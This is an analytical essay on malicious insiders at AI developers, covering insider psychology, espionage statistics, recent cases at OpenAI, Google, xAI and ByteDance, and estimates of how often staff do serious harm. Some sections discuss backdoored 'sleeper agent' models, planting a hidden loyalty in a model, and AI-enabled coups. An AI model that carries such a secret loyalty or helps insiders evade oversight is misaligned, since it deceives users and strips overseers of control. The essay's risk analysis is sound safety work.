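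In *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?*, Ruohonen and Saddiqa (2024) reviewed 82 papers. They accept that personality traits correlate with insider offences but found no coherent explanation of why. Most of the papers came from computer science, and their search found none in psychology journals. Few researchers had tried to replicate earlier results, and the methods varied so much that Ruohonen and Saddiqa thought a meta-analysis impossible. Some teams had inferred personality from the wording of employees' emails. Others used a popular set of test data from Carnegie Mellon University, but its employees and their personality scores are simulated, so it can't be used to learn how real traits relate to real crimes.

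Two findings in the review weaken the rarity assumption. Many documented culprits had technical jobs, such as system administrator or programmer, and deterrents seem to work less well on technically competent people, presumably because they know how to get around controls. But Ruohonen and Saddiqa point out that highly qualified people may also know more about security rules and professional ethics.

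Martin and Mercer judge that dark triad traits carry a "slightly higher risk" of harmful insider behaviour. They give no number, but their judgement draws on practical experience as well as research, since Martin used to run the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure. They add that security staff still struggle to find any valid and reliable sign that a person is becoming an insider threat.

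### The critical path

The most influential account of how insiders go wrong gives personality only a supporting role. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), drew on research and detailed case reports to look for a pattern common to hostile acts by insiders. Shaw, in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, describes its main stages:

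- **Predisposition.** The person arrives with a vulnerability, such as a personality or psychiatric problem, a history of breaking rules, or risky social contacts.
- **Stress.** Something at work or at home raises the risk, for example a demotion, a divorce or money trouble.
- **Concerning behaviour.** The person starts to act in ways that colleagues can see, such as picking fights or breaking security rules.
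- **Poor organisational response.** Managers ignore the behaviour, or handle it in a way that makes the person angrier.

Dark traits belong to the first stage, along with several other vulnerabilities. The stages don't have to come in strict order, since a clumsy manager can add to the stress at any point. Other things in a person's life can reduce the risk. The account is popular with analysts because it matches their experience of real cases.

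The path is also encouraging, because it implies that employers usually get a warning and a chance to help. An angry employee in financial trouble will tend to show it. But a callous person who sees an easy profit may need no crisis, and colleagues may notice nothing wrong with someone who hides his feelings well. The path could therefore describe most insiders fairly well and still miss the ones with the strongest Factor 1 traits.

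A more general difficulty is that many employees have a difficult personality, go through a divorce and quarrel with their manager without stealing anything. Case reports can show that insiders who do harm often followed this path, but not how often people who follow it go on to do harm.

### Why American spies did it

Espionage cases are the largest well-documented collection of serious insider crimes, and researchers usually sort them by motive. The traditional list is "MICE", short for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego, of which only ego sounds like a dark trait. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to the memoirs of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

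Taylor and Snow, writing about American spies in the 1990s, used a different list of motives: money, ideology, disgruntlement and ingratiation, which means spying to please or impress somebody. Money was the most common, and they thought money and disgruntlement were becoming more important and ideology less so.

PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, keeps a database of Americans involved in espionage. It found that money had declined as a primary motive since 1990 and divided loyalties had become more common as more offenders had ties to another country. Washingtonian reports that 74 per cent of spies in the 1980s acted solely for money, compared with one of the 37 caught inside the United States since 1990. According to History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, loyalty to another country was the only or main motive in fewer than a fifth of cases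 before 1990 and in about half of those since. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) later extended the series.

The change may be smaller than it looks. A spy with two motives doesn't count as acting "solely" for money, even if he was paid well, and 37 people is a small group. Counterintelligence officers who watch employees with foreign ties more closely will also catch more spies among them.

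Grievance seems to matter more among people who attack companies. Ruohonen and Saddiqa report that revenge is a frequent motive for insider attacks, and that some researchers rank it above money. Typical grievances are a refused promotion, a lack of recognition or mistreatment by a manager. Many incidents happen soon after someone resigns or loses a job.

None of this measures personality directly. A person who sells secrets for money may be callous, or desperate to pay a debt. They may also see the money as a sign of success, or as a way to get even with an employer who failed to recognise their talents. Still, loyalty, conviction and coercion can lead people with ordinary dark triad scores to spy, and together they account for a large part of recent espionage.

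Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, is the classic example of an insider who spied out of conviction. He worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos during the Second World War and passed its design to the Soviet Union, taking almost no money for it. His colleagues liked and trusted him, and he confessed in 1950 only after American codebreakers had found references to him in Soviet wartime cables. An employer screening for greedy or arrogant scientists would have had no reason to single him out.

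### People who never get caught

Almost all the evidence in the last two sections comes from insiders who were caught. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason, but that figure can include only the traitors who have been found. Martin and Mercer warn that the best insiders may never be found, and that organisations often mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of insiders.

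Undetected cases distort the picture of what insiders are like as well as how many there are. Suppose ten impulsive people and ten patient people steal secrets, and investigators catch eight of the impulsive ones but only two of the patient ones. Eight of the ten known thieves will then be impulsive, although only half of all the thieves were. A security team that learns from the known cases will focus too much on impulsive people and too little on patient ones.

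The case files probably overstate the share of impulsive psychopaths, who are easier to catch than average, and understate the share of careful Machiavellians, who are harder to catch. Descriptions made after an arrest are also unreliable, because colleagues who know that a man sold secrets may remember him as more arrogant than they thought at the time. And even if a third of all convicted insiders were narcissistic, that would mean little without knowing how many of their innocent colleagues were too.

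Ruohonen and Saddiqa note that organisations and police forces publish no convenient data on the insiders they catch, so outside researchers can't easily examine the known cases either.

A better study would measure everyone's traits at hiring and then track who did serious harm, but it would find very few cases. If 1 in 1,000 employees eventually did such harm, a study of 10,000 people would include about ten culprits over their whole careers, and perhaps one of them would be a high scorer. The study would also miss any culprits who were never detected.

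### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

Bruce Ivins, whom Amodei gives as an example, had worked on anthrax vaccines for about 20 years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Ivins helped the FBI analyse the spores. Years later he became its main suspect, and in July 2008 he killed himself as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

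He had shown many warning signs beforehand. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts who reviewed his medical records found a long history of psychological problems, and judged that it would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known. He had broken into university sorority houses. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman, and he wrote to a friend about paranoid thoughts he could not control. But no single person knew all of this, and his laboratory regarded him as a valued expert.

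It remains disputed whether Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters. The evidence was circumstantial, and no jury ever heard it. Prosecutors relied heavily on genetic tests that linked the spores to a flask in his charge, which other people could also use, and on late nights in the laboratory that he could not explain well. In 2011 the US National Research Council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Some of his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared them unnoticed. Prosecutors also had to infer a motive, and suggested that he had wanted to rescue a struggling vaccine programme.

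If Ivins was guilty, his case fits the critical path almost perfectly, with an old vulnerability, a threat to his life's work, visible distress and an employer who did not act. It would also mean that he committed the crime despite two decades of respected scientific work. The case is much weaker evidence about dark traits, because nobody seems to have measured them in Ivins, and the distress and paranoid thoughts in his records are not part of the dark triad. An employer who screened only for callousness and manipulation might well have cleared him.

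### Two separate questions

Dark traits probably raise the risk of serious insider harm, since every trait in the triad correlates with ordinary misconduct and with vengeful intentions. To roughly estimate how much, suppose that 1 in 1,000 employees will at some point do serious deliberate harm, and that a trait and the tendency to do such harm both follow a bell curve. The table gives the risk for someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the trait.

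| Correlation between the trait and the tendency to do serious harm | Where the number comes from | Risk for a high scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No link at all | 1 in 1,000 |
| .07 | Psychopathy and misconduct (*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad*) | 1.6 in 1,000 |
| .10 | Illustrative weak link | 1.8 in 1,000 |
| .25 | Machiavellianism and misconduct (*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad*) | 3.7 in 1,000 |
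| .43 | Narcissism and misconduct (*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad*) | 6.8 in 1,000 |

All but two of these correlations are for ordinary misconduct. The link with serious crime could be weaker, because serious crime depends so much on debts, grievances, foreign recruiters and luck. It could also be stronger, because most people will take a long lunch but would not ruin a colleague or an employer, and callous people may be willing to do both. Martin and Mercer's "slightly" would fit the top half of the table. Two to four times the usual risk seems a reasonable guess, and even at the bottom of the table, 993 in 1,000 high scorers would never do serious harm.

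Most harmful insiders probably don't have dark traits, if having a trait means scoring above the two-standard-deviation cutoff. Only about 2 per cent of people score that high, so they could be four times as likely as everyone else to do harm and still account for a small minority of cases.

The answer changes with a looser definition. If the correlation is .25, the average culprit scores about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, higher than roughly 80 per cent of his colleagues. If it is .10, he scores higher than about 63 per cent. The typical malicious insider may well be a little more callous or self-important than the people around him, but so are many employees who will never do anything wrong.

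## What have insiders at AI developers done, and what could one do?

The publicly known cases at AI developers mostly involve technical staff who copied confidential information or are accused of doing so. None is reported to have caused lasting damage. But some employees have access to things far more dangerous than documents, and company leaders could do more harm than any engineer, with fewer people able to stop them.

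### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, a security team at OpenAI was sweeping an executive conference room for listening devices when it found an audio recorder hidden behind a television (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). OpenAI told Forlini that the recorder was sophisticated and built to evade detection.

On 9 October the company dismissed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and the FBI arrested him. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint. Prosecutors allege that he planted the device around 28 September. They say that cameras filmed him near the room on several dates before the device was found, and that he had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there. The single charge, intercepting oral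 communications, carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026), and no court has yet tried the allegations.

If the allegations are true, his most useful access was his building pass, because his job didn't include him in those meetings. Forlini reports that the FBI claims he used a workplace software tool to ask where executives met and asked a chatbot for advice on making recordings. OpenAI says it used its own models to understand the device and work out who had planted it. The FBI also says he returned to the room on 5 October and looked behind the television. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security, though it isn't clear whether OpenAI had restricted his access by then.

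OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since said that his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens from OpenAI meetings or conversations throughout September (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). If so, a device planted on 28 September cannot have made most of the September recordings, and the recording went on for weeks before anybody at the company noticed. Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

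The motive is unknown. Prosecutors have stressed his ties to Saudi Arabia, including frequent messages to a member of the royal family, but have not charged him with espionage (Constantin 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for the Saudi government. On 24 November a magistrate judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Prosecutors have since asked the court to return him to custody (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

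### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, has gone to trial. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) recounts the evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. Much of it described the chips and software that Google uses to train AI. In the same period he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own AI company. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

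His motive therefore looks mainly commercial. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government and wrote that he wanted to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power.

According to the 2024 indictment, Google searched Ding's past network activity only after it learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. By then, about 19 months had passed since his first uploads. Camera footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's pass at a Google building while Ding was in China, which made him appear to be at work.

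In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On 20 August the judge overturned part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), upholding the theft conviction but acquitting him of espionage because the evidence did not prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing the theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on his company and on four entities belonging to a Chinese investment group.

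The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but it went unnoticed for a year and a half at one of the world's most experienced technology companies, so the description is not very reassuring for other AI developers. Nobody seems to have reported that Ding's company built a working supercomputer, so the harm to Google may have been small.

### Sabotage, tampering and leaks

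In August 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued a former engineer. It alleged that he sold about $7 million of his xAI shares, then copied confidential files about Grok shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The company said it had found the copying in a routine review of security logs. The alleged motive was to advance his career, and any harm would be to xAI's competitive position. These are one side's claims in a civil suit.

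Two other incidents at xAI involved changes to its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's standing instructions told it to disregard sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI manager said an employee had added the line without approval, believing it would help. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and said whoever made it had bypassed its code review. It did not name the person or give a motive. Users discovered both changes quickly because the results were so odd, and xAI reversed them. A subtler change might have lasted much longer.

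The clearest allegation of sabotage comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The company dismissed an intern in August 2024, saying he had maliciously interfered with the training of AI models in a research project, and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Chinese media reported that he was unhappy with how the company allocated computing power. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial models and that rumours of enormous losses were exaggerated. A few months after his dismissal, a paper with him as lead author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. If ByteDance's account is right, the rarity assumption failed in this case, at least for a fairly minor kind of malice.

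Model weights have also leaked, but no publicly known leak came through an employee of a leading developer. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral said that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. The leak appears to have done little harm.

### What these cases can't tell us

None of these cases is evidence about dark traits. Nobody has published personality test results for anyone involved, and at least one of the accused denies the accusation.

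The cases also leave out insiders who were never caught. For example, a researcher who memorises a training method and describes it to a competitor leaves no copied files or hidden recorder to find. Companies may also prefer to dismiss a thief quietly, since a lawsuit brings bad publicity and may expose more secrets.

The public may still learn little about what insiders do, even if regulators learn more. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for the reports that new laws in California and New York require from developers. They want each developer to describe its staff vetting, its records of security violations and the number of people with each level of access. But they recommend sending this to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of the defences could help a malicious insider. That seems sensible,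 though it means the public will still hear about insiders mainly from courts and journalists.

### Why access to an AI developer matters so much

Delaney and colleagues argue that AI models kept inside a company make malicious insiders more dangerous because the models are both valuable targets for theft or sabotage and powerful tools for whoever uses them. They list three main kinds of harm: theft of model weights, sabotage of AI research, and direct misuse of a model for something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

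**Theft of weights.** A stolen copy of a model works as well as the original and needs only suitable computers to run on. The thief can remove its safety training, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Most stolen secrets are less immediately useful. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after Klaus Fuchs passed on the American design, because it still had to produce the plutonium and build the weapon. Similarly, Ding's documents described how to build a supercomputer, but anyone using them would still have had to build it.

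An insider could sabotage an AI developer by corrupting the data or tests it uses to train new models, or by undermining its safety research. Delaney and colleagues warn that such damage could compound and be hard to detect, because developers increasingly use each generation of models to help build the next. An ordinary software company can usually find and replace a saboteur's faulty code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way to see what is wrong with them.

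**Misuse.** Staff can use new models before anyone else. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before announcing it. For testing and research, developers also keep "helpful-only" versions without the public product's safety filters. An employee with access to one could ask for help that the public version would refuse.

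They expect this gap to widen if companies become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. An insider would then have access to abilities that no outsider could match or defend against. But when a company releases its best model within weeks, an insider's advantage is brief.

A fourth possibility is a **hidden loyalty**, which the paper covers only as part of sabotage. Someone could train a model to secretly serve a particular person's interests while behaving normally with everybody else. If governments and companies came to rely on that model, or on later models it had helped train, that person would have influence throughout their work without their knowledge.

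Research on hidden behaviour in models suggests that secretly training a model to be loyal to one person is at least technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and in some cases taught the model to hide it better. However, the experiment used a crude trigger and a simple behaviour, whereas a lasting loyalty would have to work in situations its designer never foresaw.

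Detecting a hidden aim is possible but seems to depend on access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Customers normally have only the fourth team's level of access. So the people best placed to discover a hidden loyalty would be colleagues of the person who created it, and they would first need a reason to look.

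### Seizing power

The most extreme harm an insider could do is use AI to take control of a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) argues that very advanced AI would remove an obstacle to this, which is the need for many people's cooperation. Anyone seizing power illegally has so far needed the help of people such as soldiers, police and officials, and coups often fail because some of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might no longer need their consent.

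"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three main risks. A leader could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law or the institution. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, perhaps ones that an army later uses. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at things like hacking, strategy or weapons design. Heads of state and generals could exploit some of these risks, but the leaders of AI companies are well placed to exploit the last two.

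Much of this is speculative. It assumes that AI will be able to replace soldiers and officials, and that institutions will adopt it without adequate checks. An AI company also depends on electricity, chips and the goodwill of the government whose power it would usurp. Still, the argument requires only that others come to trust systems the company's leaders control, not that those leaders have their own army.

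### Engineers, researchers and executives

The harm an insider could do alone depends largely on their job. The table describes a typical company, but practices will vary considerably between developers.

| Role | What this person could do alone | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer | Copy documents and code that the job requires; slip a small harmful change past a reviewer; spy on colleagues | Managers, code reviewers and security staff |
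| Senior researcher with deep access | Perhaps copy model weights; corrupt training data, tests or safety research in ways that few people would understand | A handful of equally expert colleagues, and security staff who limit and record access |
| Executive | Perhaps little by hand, but he or she can order work, relax rules, dismiss objectors and decide who learns what | The board, major investors, senior staff who refuse, governments and courts |

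Almost all the known cases involve people in the first row, or not far above it. There are more of them, and they are easier to catch because they have to break rules that somebody else enforces. A junior engineer acting alone would probably find it hard to steal a leading model's weights or plant a lasting loyalty in it, because both usually require permissions that the company gives to few people.

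Senior researchers are perhaps the most dangerous insiders to act alone. Colleagues expect them to run unusual experiments and look at sensitive files, so their activity resembles normal work even when it isn't. If only three people understand part of a training process and one of them deliberately introduces a flaw, people outside the group will see a technical problem, and the other two may see an honest mistake.

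An executive may not have written code for years and would need other people to carry out almost any plan, but he has far more ways to get them to do so. He can split a project so that no team sees all of it, or describe a secret loyalty in a model as a security feature. Most employees have a manager who can overrule them, but a chief executive has a board that meets a few times a year and gets most of its information from him.

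Legal power to remove a chief executive isn't always enough either. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave. The dispute didn't involve any of the harms described here, and the staff may well have been right. But it suggests that a board, whatever its reasons, may be unable to remove a leader whom employees and investors support.

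### Fewer people to persuade

A secret project inside a company normally needs engineers to write the code, others to approve it, and more people to run the computers. Any of them might refuse, resign or tell a journalist. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can already do a good deal of this work, so they could make such a project much easier for an executive to carry out.

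Suppose that each person asked to join a harmful project has a 30 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it, independently of the others. If the project needs ten people, the chance that all of them go along with it is about 3 per cent (0.7^10). If AI agents do most of the work and the project needs only two people, the chance is 49 per cent. The 30 per cent figure is invented, and real conspirators would choose people they trusted, so the chance for ten people would often be higher than 3 per cent. But replacing eight of the ten with agents would still remove eight chances for someone to object.

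Whether agents remove those chances depends on how the company sets them up. A well-trained agent may refuse to take part in something plainly harmful, and its activity is easier to record than a conversation between two engineers. A company could also have agents check each other's work and report anything suspicious to several people. A leader who can use versions of the agents without safeguards, or change who receives the reports, would avoid most of these checks.

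Delaney and colleagues also warn that agents that automate AI research will need extensive access to a company's code, computers and training systems, and may work too fast for people to follow. An insider who directs such agents could use that access to make a harmful change, which would be among thousands that no person had read.

AI agents help insiders at every level. They mainly give a junior engineer skills he lacks, such as finding weaknesses in an unfamiliar system. An executive already has skilled staff, so he mainly gains workers who are less likely to object. If employees' refusal to help is now the main thing preventing abuse by leaders, agents will make those leaders' character matter more.

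### The case for worrying about malevolent leaders

Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that the character of leaders deserves special attention. They call people "malevolent" if they show clear signs of at least some highly elevated dark traits (the dark triad and sadism). They worry most about people who are cold but self-controlled, meaning high in Factor 1 of psychopathy and low in Factor 2.

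Their argument starts from history. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have been extremely narcissistic and to have enjoyed cruelty, and each was directly involved in some of the worst atrocities of the twentieth century. Althaus and Baumann think that people like this often rise to power, partly because they want it so badly. Advanced AI would then let them do even more harm, in several ways:

- They take more risks, so a malevolent leader of an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions.
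- They are more willing to make threats and less interested in compromise, which makes conflicts more likely to escalate. AI systems might inherit some of these attitudes.
- A sadistic leader could use the technology to cause suffering on an unprecedented scale.
- One person or a small group might gain permanent control of the world. Past tyrannies ended partly because tyrants die and their subordinates turn on them, and advanced technology might prevent both.

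Overall, Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risks such as war "fairly weak". They accept that political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than the dictators' personalities do. They also note that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm than in leaders who did good.

There is better evidence that individual leaders matter at all. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths is more or less random. Economic growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain, but mainly in autocracies, where leaders face few constraints. The study didn't measure personality, so it can't show that malevolence caused the changes. It does suggest that a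 leader's qualities matter more when nobody can overrule him, and a chief executive who controls his board is in a somewhat similar position.

### Recklessness, rivalry and ideology

Many people who worry about AI think that malevolence is a distraction from more common dangers. A leader could cause a catastrophe without being cruel, by being overconfident about a technology that nobody fully understands or too busy to read a warning from their own safety team.

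Rivalry could push even careful leaders into taking such risks. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build a powerful AI first. No team wants a disaster, but each can go faster by spending less effort on safety. Adding teams to the model can increase the danger, and so can letting teams know how far ahead their rivals are. If this is roughly how competition between AI developers works, replacing a malevolent leader with a decent one would help less than changing the incentives that both face.

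Ideology can also lead people with ordinary personalities to do great harm, as the Fuchs case suggests. Someone at an AI developer might plant a hidden loyalty in a model to protect the world from a rival company or a government they consider dangerous.

Althaus and Baumann reply that these explanations overlap with theirs. They cite studies in which people with dark traits were more attracted to political extremism and violence, and to extreme risks. A malevolent leader might therefore also be the most reckless and the most eager to race. Once a danger becomes obvious, a merely careless leader has every reason to stop, while someone who wants power for himself may see an opportunity.

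Suppose that 4 per cent of senior leaders score high enough on psychopathy to be a concern, in line with the estimate for leaders above. To account for half of all the risk, they would have to be, on average, 24 times as dangerous as the other leaders. If they were only four times as dangerous, which is the top of the range suggested above for serious harm by insiders, they would account for about 14 per cent of the risk. People who are malevolent in Althaus and Baumann's sense are rarer, so each would have to be even more dangerous for them to account for the same share.

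For accidents caused by haste, 24 times seems far too high, because ordinary leaders under pressure cut corners too. It may be too low for deliberate attempts to seize permanent power, since most people would probably never try that even if they had the means.

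## How many malicious capable insiders should an AI developer expect?

An AI developer with about 5,000 employees should expect roughly a hundred of them to score very high on psychopathy, if its staff resemble the groups that psychologists have studied. It should also expect insiders to deliberately cause serious harm between once every two years and three times a year, and most of those insiders to have ordinary scores. Employees who want to cause a catastrophe are far rarer, and most companies probably have none. All these figures depend on assumptions, some of which are little better than guesses.

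### The chance that a group includes a high scorer

A trait can be rare among individuals and still likely to turn up somewhere in an organisation. If a share p of people score high on it, the chance that none of N people do is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table applies this formula to groups of 10 and 50 people, and gives the expected number of high scorers in a company of 5,300. Fifty is an assumed number for the staff with the deepest access, such as those who can copy model weights. Anthropic reported 5,300 employees for 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

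| Share who score high | Where the share comes from | Chance of at least one among 10 people | Chance of at least one among 50 people | Expected number among 5,300 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Assumed, for a company that is very good at keeping them out | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 1.2% | General population, Hare's checklist | 11% | 45% | 64 |
| 2% | IT workers, two-standard-deviation cutoff | 18% | 64% | 106 |
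| 4.5% | General population, all tests | 37% | 90% | 239 |

The last three shares come from different tests with different cutoffs, and 2 per cent fits the evidence on technical staff best. At that rate, a group of 35 has an even chance of including a high scorer. To cut the share from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a company would have to reject 19 of every 20 high scorers it would otherwise have hired, and about five would still work there. These traits help slightly with promotion, so 3.5 per cent is a better guess if the 50 people are senior leaders. The chance of at least one high scorer among them then rises to 83 per cent.

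The formula treats each employee as an independent draw, but colleagues aren't independent, because managers tend to hire people they know and get on with. Suppose that half of all companies had no high scorers and the other half had 4 per cent. The average would still be 2 per cent, but the chance that a group of 50 at a randomly chosen company included at least one high scorer would fall from 64 to 44 per cent. At the companies with high scorers, a group of 50 would have an average of two.

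The size of the group is the easiest number for a company to change. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), RAND, an American research organisation, prioritised reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems in its 2024 report on securing model weights. Cutting the group from 50 people to 10 would lower the chance of including a high scorer from 64 per cent to 18 per cent.

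### From traits to acts

The next step is to count serious acts, since a high score harms nobody by itself. A "serious act" here means deliberate theft, sabotage, spying or misuse of systems that is bad enough for an employer to go to the police or to court if it found out.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of staff | 5,300 | Reported by Anthropic |
| Share who score high | 2% | Estimated from studies of other groups |
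| Serious acts by everyone else | 1 per 2,000 people a year | Assumed |
| High scorers' rate compared with everyone else's | 5 times | Assumed; slightly above the two to four times suggested earlier |

With these inputs, the 5,194 employees with ordinary scores commit about 2.6 serious acts a year between them, and the 106 high scorers commit about 0.27. The total is about 2.9 a year, and high scorers account for 9 per cent of it. At a developer with 2,000 staff, the total would be about 1.1 a year, with the same share from high scorers.

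Growth alone can therefore create a new problem for a company. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. On these assumptions, its expected number of serious acts rose from 0.5 to 2.9 a year in 21 months, without any change in the kind of people it hired.

The presence of a high scorer among the 50 people with the deepest access is a poor guide to the danger. The chance that at least one of them scores high is 64 per cent, but the chance that a high scorer among them commits a serious act within ten years is only about 2.5 per cent. The chance that anyone in the group does so is about 24 per cent, so most of the risk comes from people with ordinary scores.

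### Which assumptions matter most

| Change to the inputs | Serious acts a year | High scorers' share of the acts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.9 | 9% |
| 1% of staff score high | 2.8 | 5% |
| 4.5% of staff score high | 3.1 | 19% |
| High scorers are 2 times as likely to act | 2.7 | 4% |
| High scorers are 20 times as likely to act | 3.7 | 29% |
| Everyone else acts at 1 per 10,000 a year | 0.6 | 9% |
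| Everyone else acts at 1 per 1.5 million a year | 0.004 | 9% |

The number of seriously harmful acts depends mostly on how many people work at the company and how often ordinary employees commit them. Raising the share of employees who score high on dark traits from 2 to 4.5 per cent adds only 9 per cent to the total.

The share of serious acts that high scorers commit depends only on how common they are and how much more likely they are than others to commit one. If they make up 2% of staff, they would commit half of all serious acts only if they were 49 times as likely as everyone else to commit one. Nothing in the research on misconduct suggests a ratio that high.

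This count treats all serious acts as equally bad, though some do more damage than others. If the average act by a high scorer did five times as much damage as the average act by anyone else, high scorers would cause about a third of the damage. Calculating people could plausibly do that much more damage per act, but there seem to be no data on this.

Some clinical evidence fits the conclusion that most culprits are ordinary people. NOIR4USA describes the findings of David Charney, a psychiatrist who worked with insider spies. He concluded that most were normal, rightly trusted employees who made terrible choices in particular circumstances, rather than flawed people who had slipped through vetting. However, a manipulative spy has good reason to present himself to a psychiatrist as a decent man who had a crisis, so Charney may have underestimated how many were callous from the start.

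### How often do insiders do serious harm?

No AI developer seems to publish how often its staff commit serious acts. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden tampering with AI models, mentions accusations against engineers at Google and Yahoo and against an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training. We can't calculate a rate from these incidents without also knowing how many people worked at such companies and how many incidents stayed secret.

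Espionage is the insider crime with the best statistics. Herbig (2017) analysed 67 Americans who began espionage-related offences between 1990 and 2015, or about 2.6 a year. A speaker in the recorded talk *Control & Computer Security* says about four million people hold US security clearances. That implies roughly 1 known offender per 1.5 million cleared people a year, or about 1 in 75,000 over a 20-year career, which is not far from Taylor and Snow's estimate for treason. At this rate, a company of 5,300 people would have a case about once every 280 years.

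The Cato Institute (2021), an American think tank, found an even lower rate. It identified 1,485 people who spied on US soil for governments or companies between 1990 and 2019. The chance that a native-born American spied and was identified was about 1 in 13.1 million a year. That rate is of little use to an employer, because most Americans have no access to secrets they could sell.

Even the rate for cleared staff is probably much too low for AI developers. It leaves out spies who were never caught and serious acts other than spying. Cleared staff have also passed a government background investigation and know they could go to prison for decades. However, some of Herbig's offenders had no clearance, and including them makes the rate for cleared staff too high.

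The known cases at AI developers give a very rough alternative estimate. Since the start of 2025, at least one insider at xAI and one at OpenAI have faced public allegations of theft or spying. If these two companies and Anthropic employed a combined average of 10,000 people over those two years, two cases would be 1 per 10,000 employees a year. If only one serious act in five becomes public, the true rate is 1 per 2,000, the rate assumed above. Both the headcount and the one in five are guesses, and the cases are only allegations.

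There is even less evidence on the theft of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025. If staff at the leading developers had worked a total of 20,000 person-years by then (also a guess), zero cases would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 per 7,000 people a year. This generously assumes that every theft becomes public.

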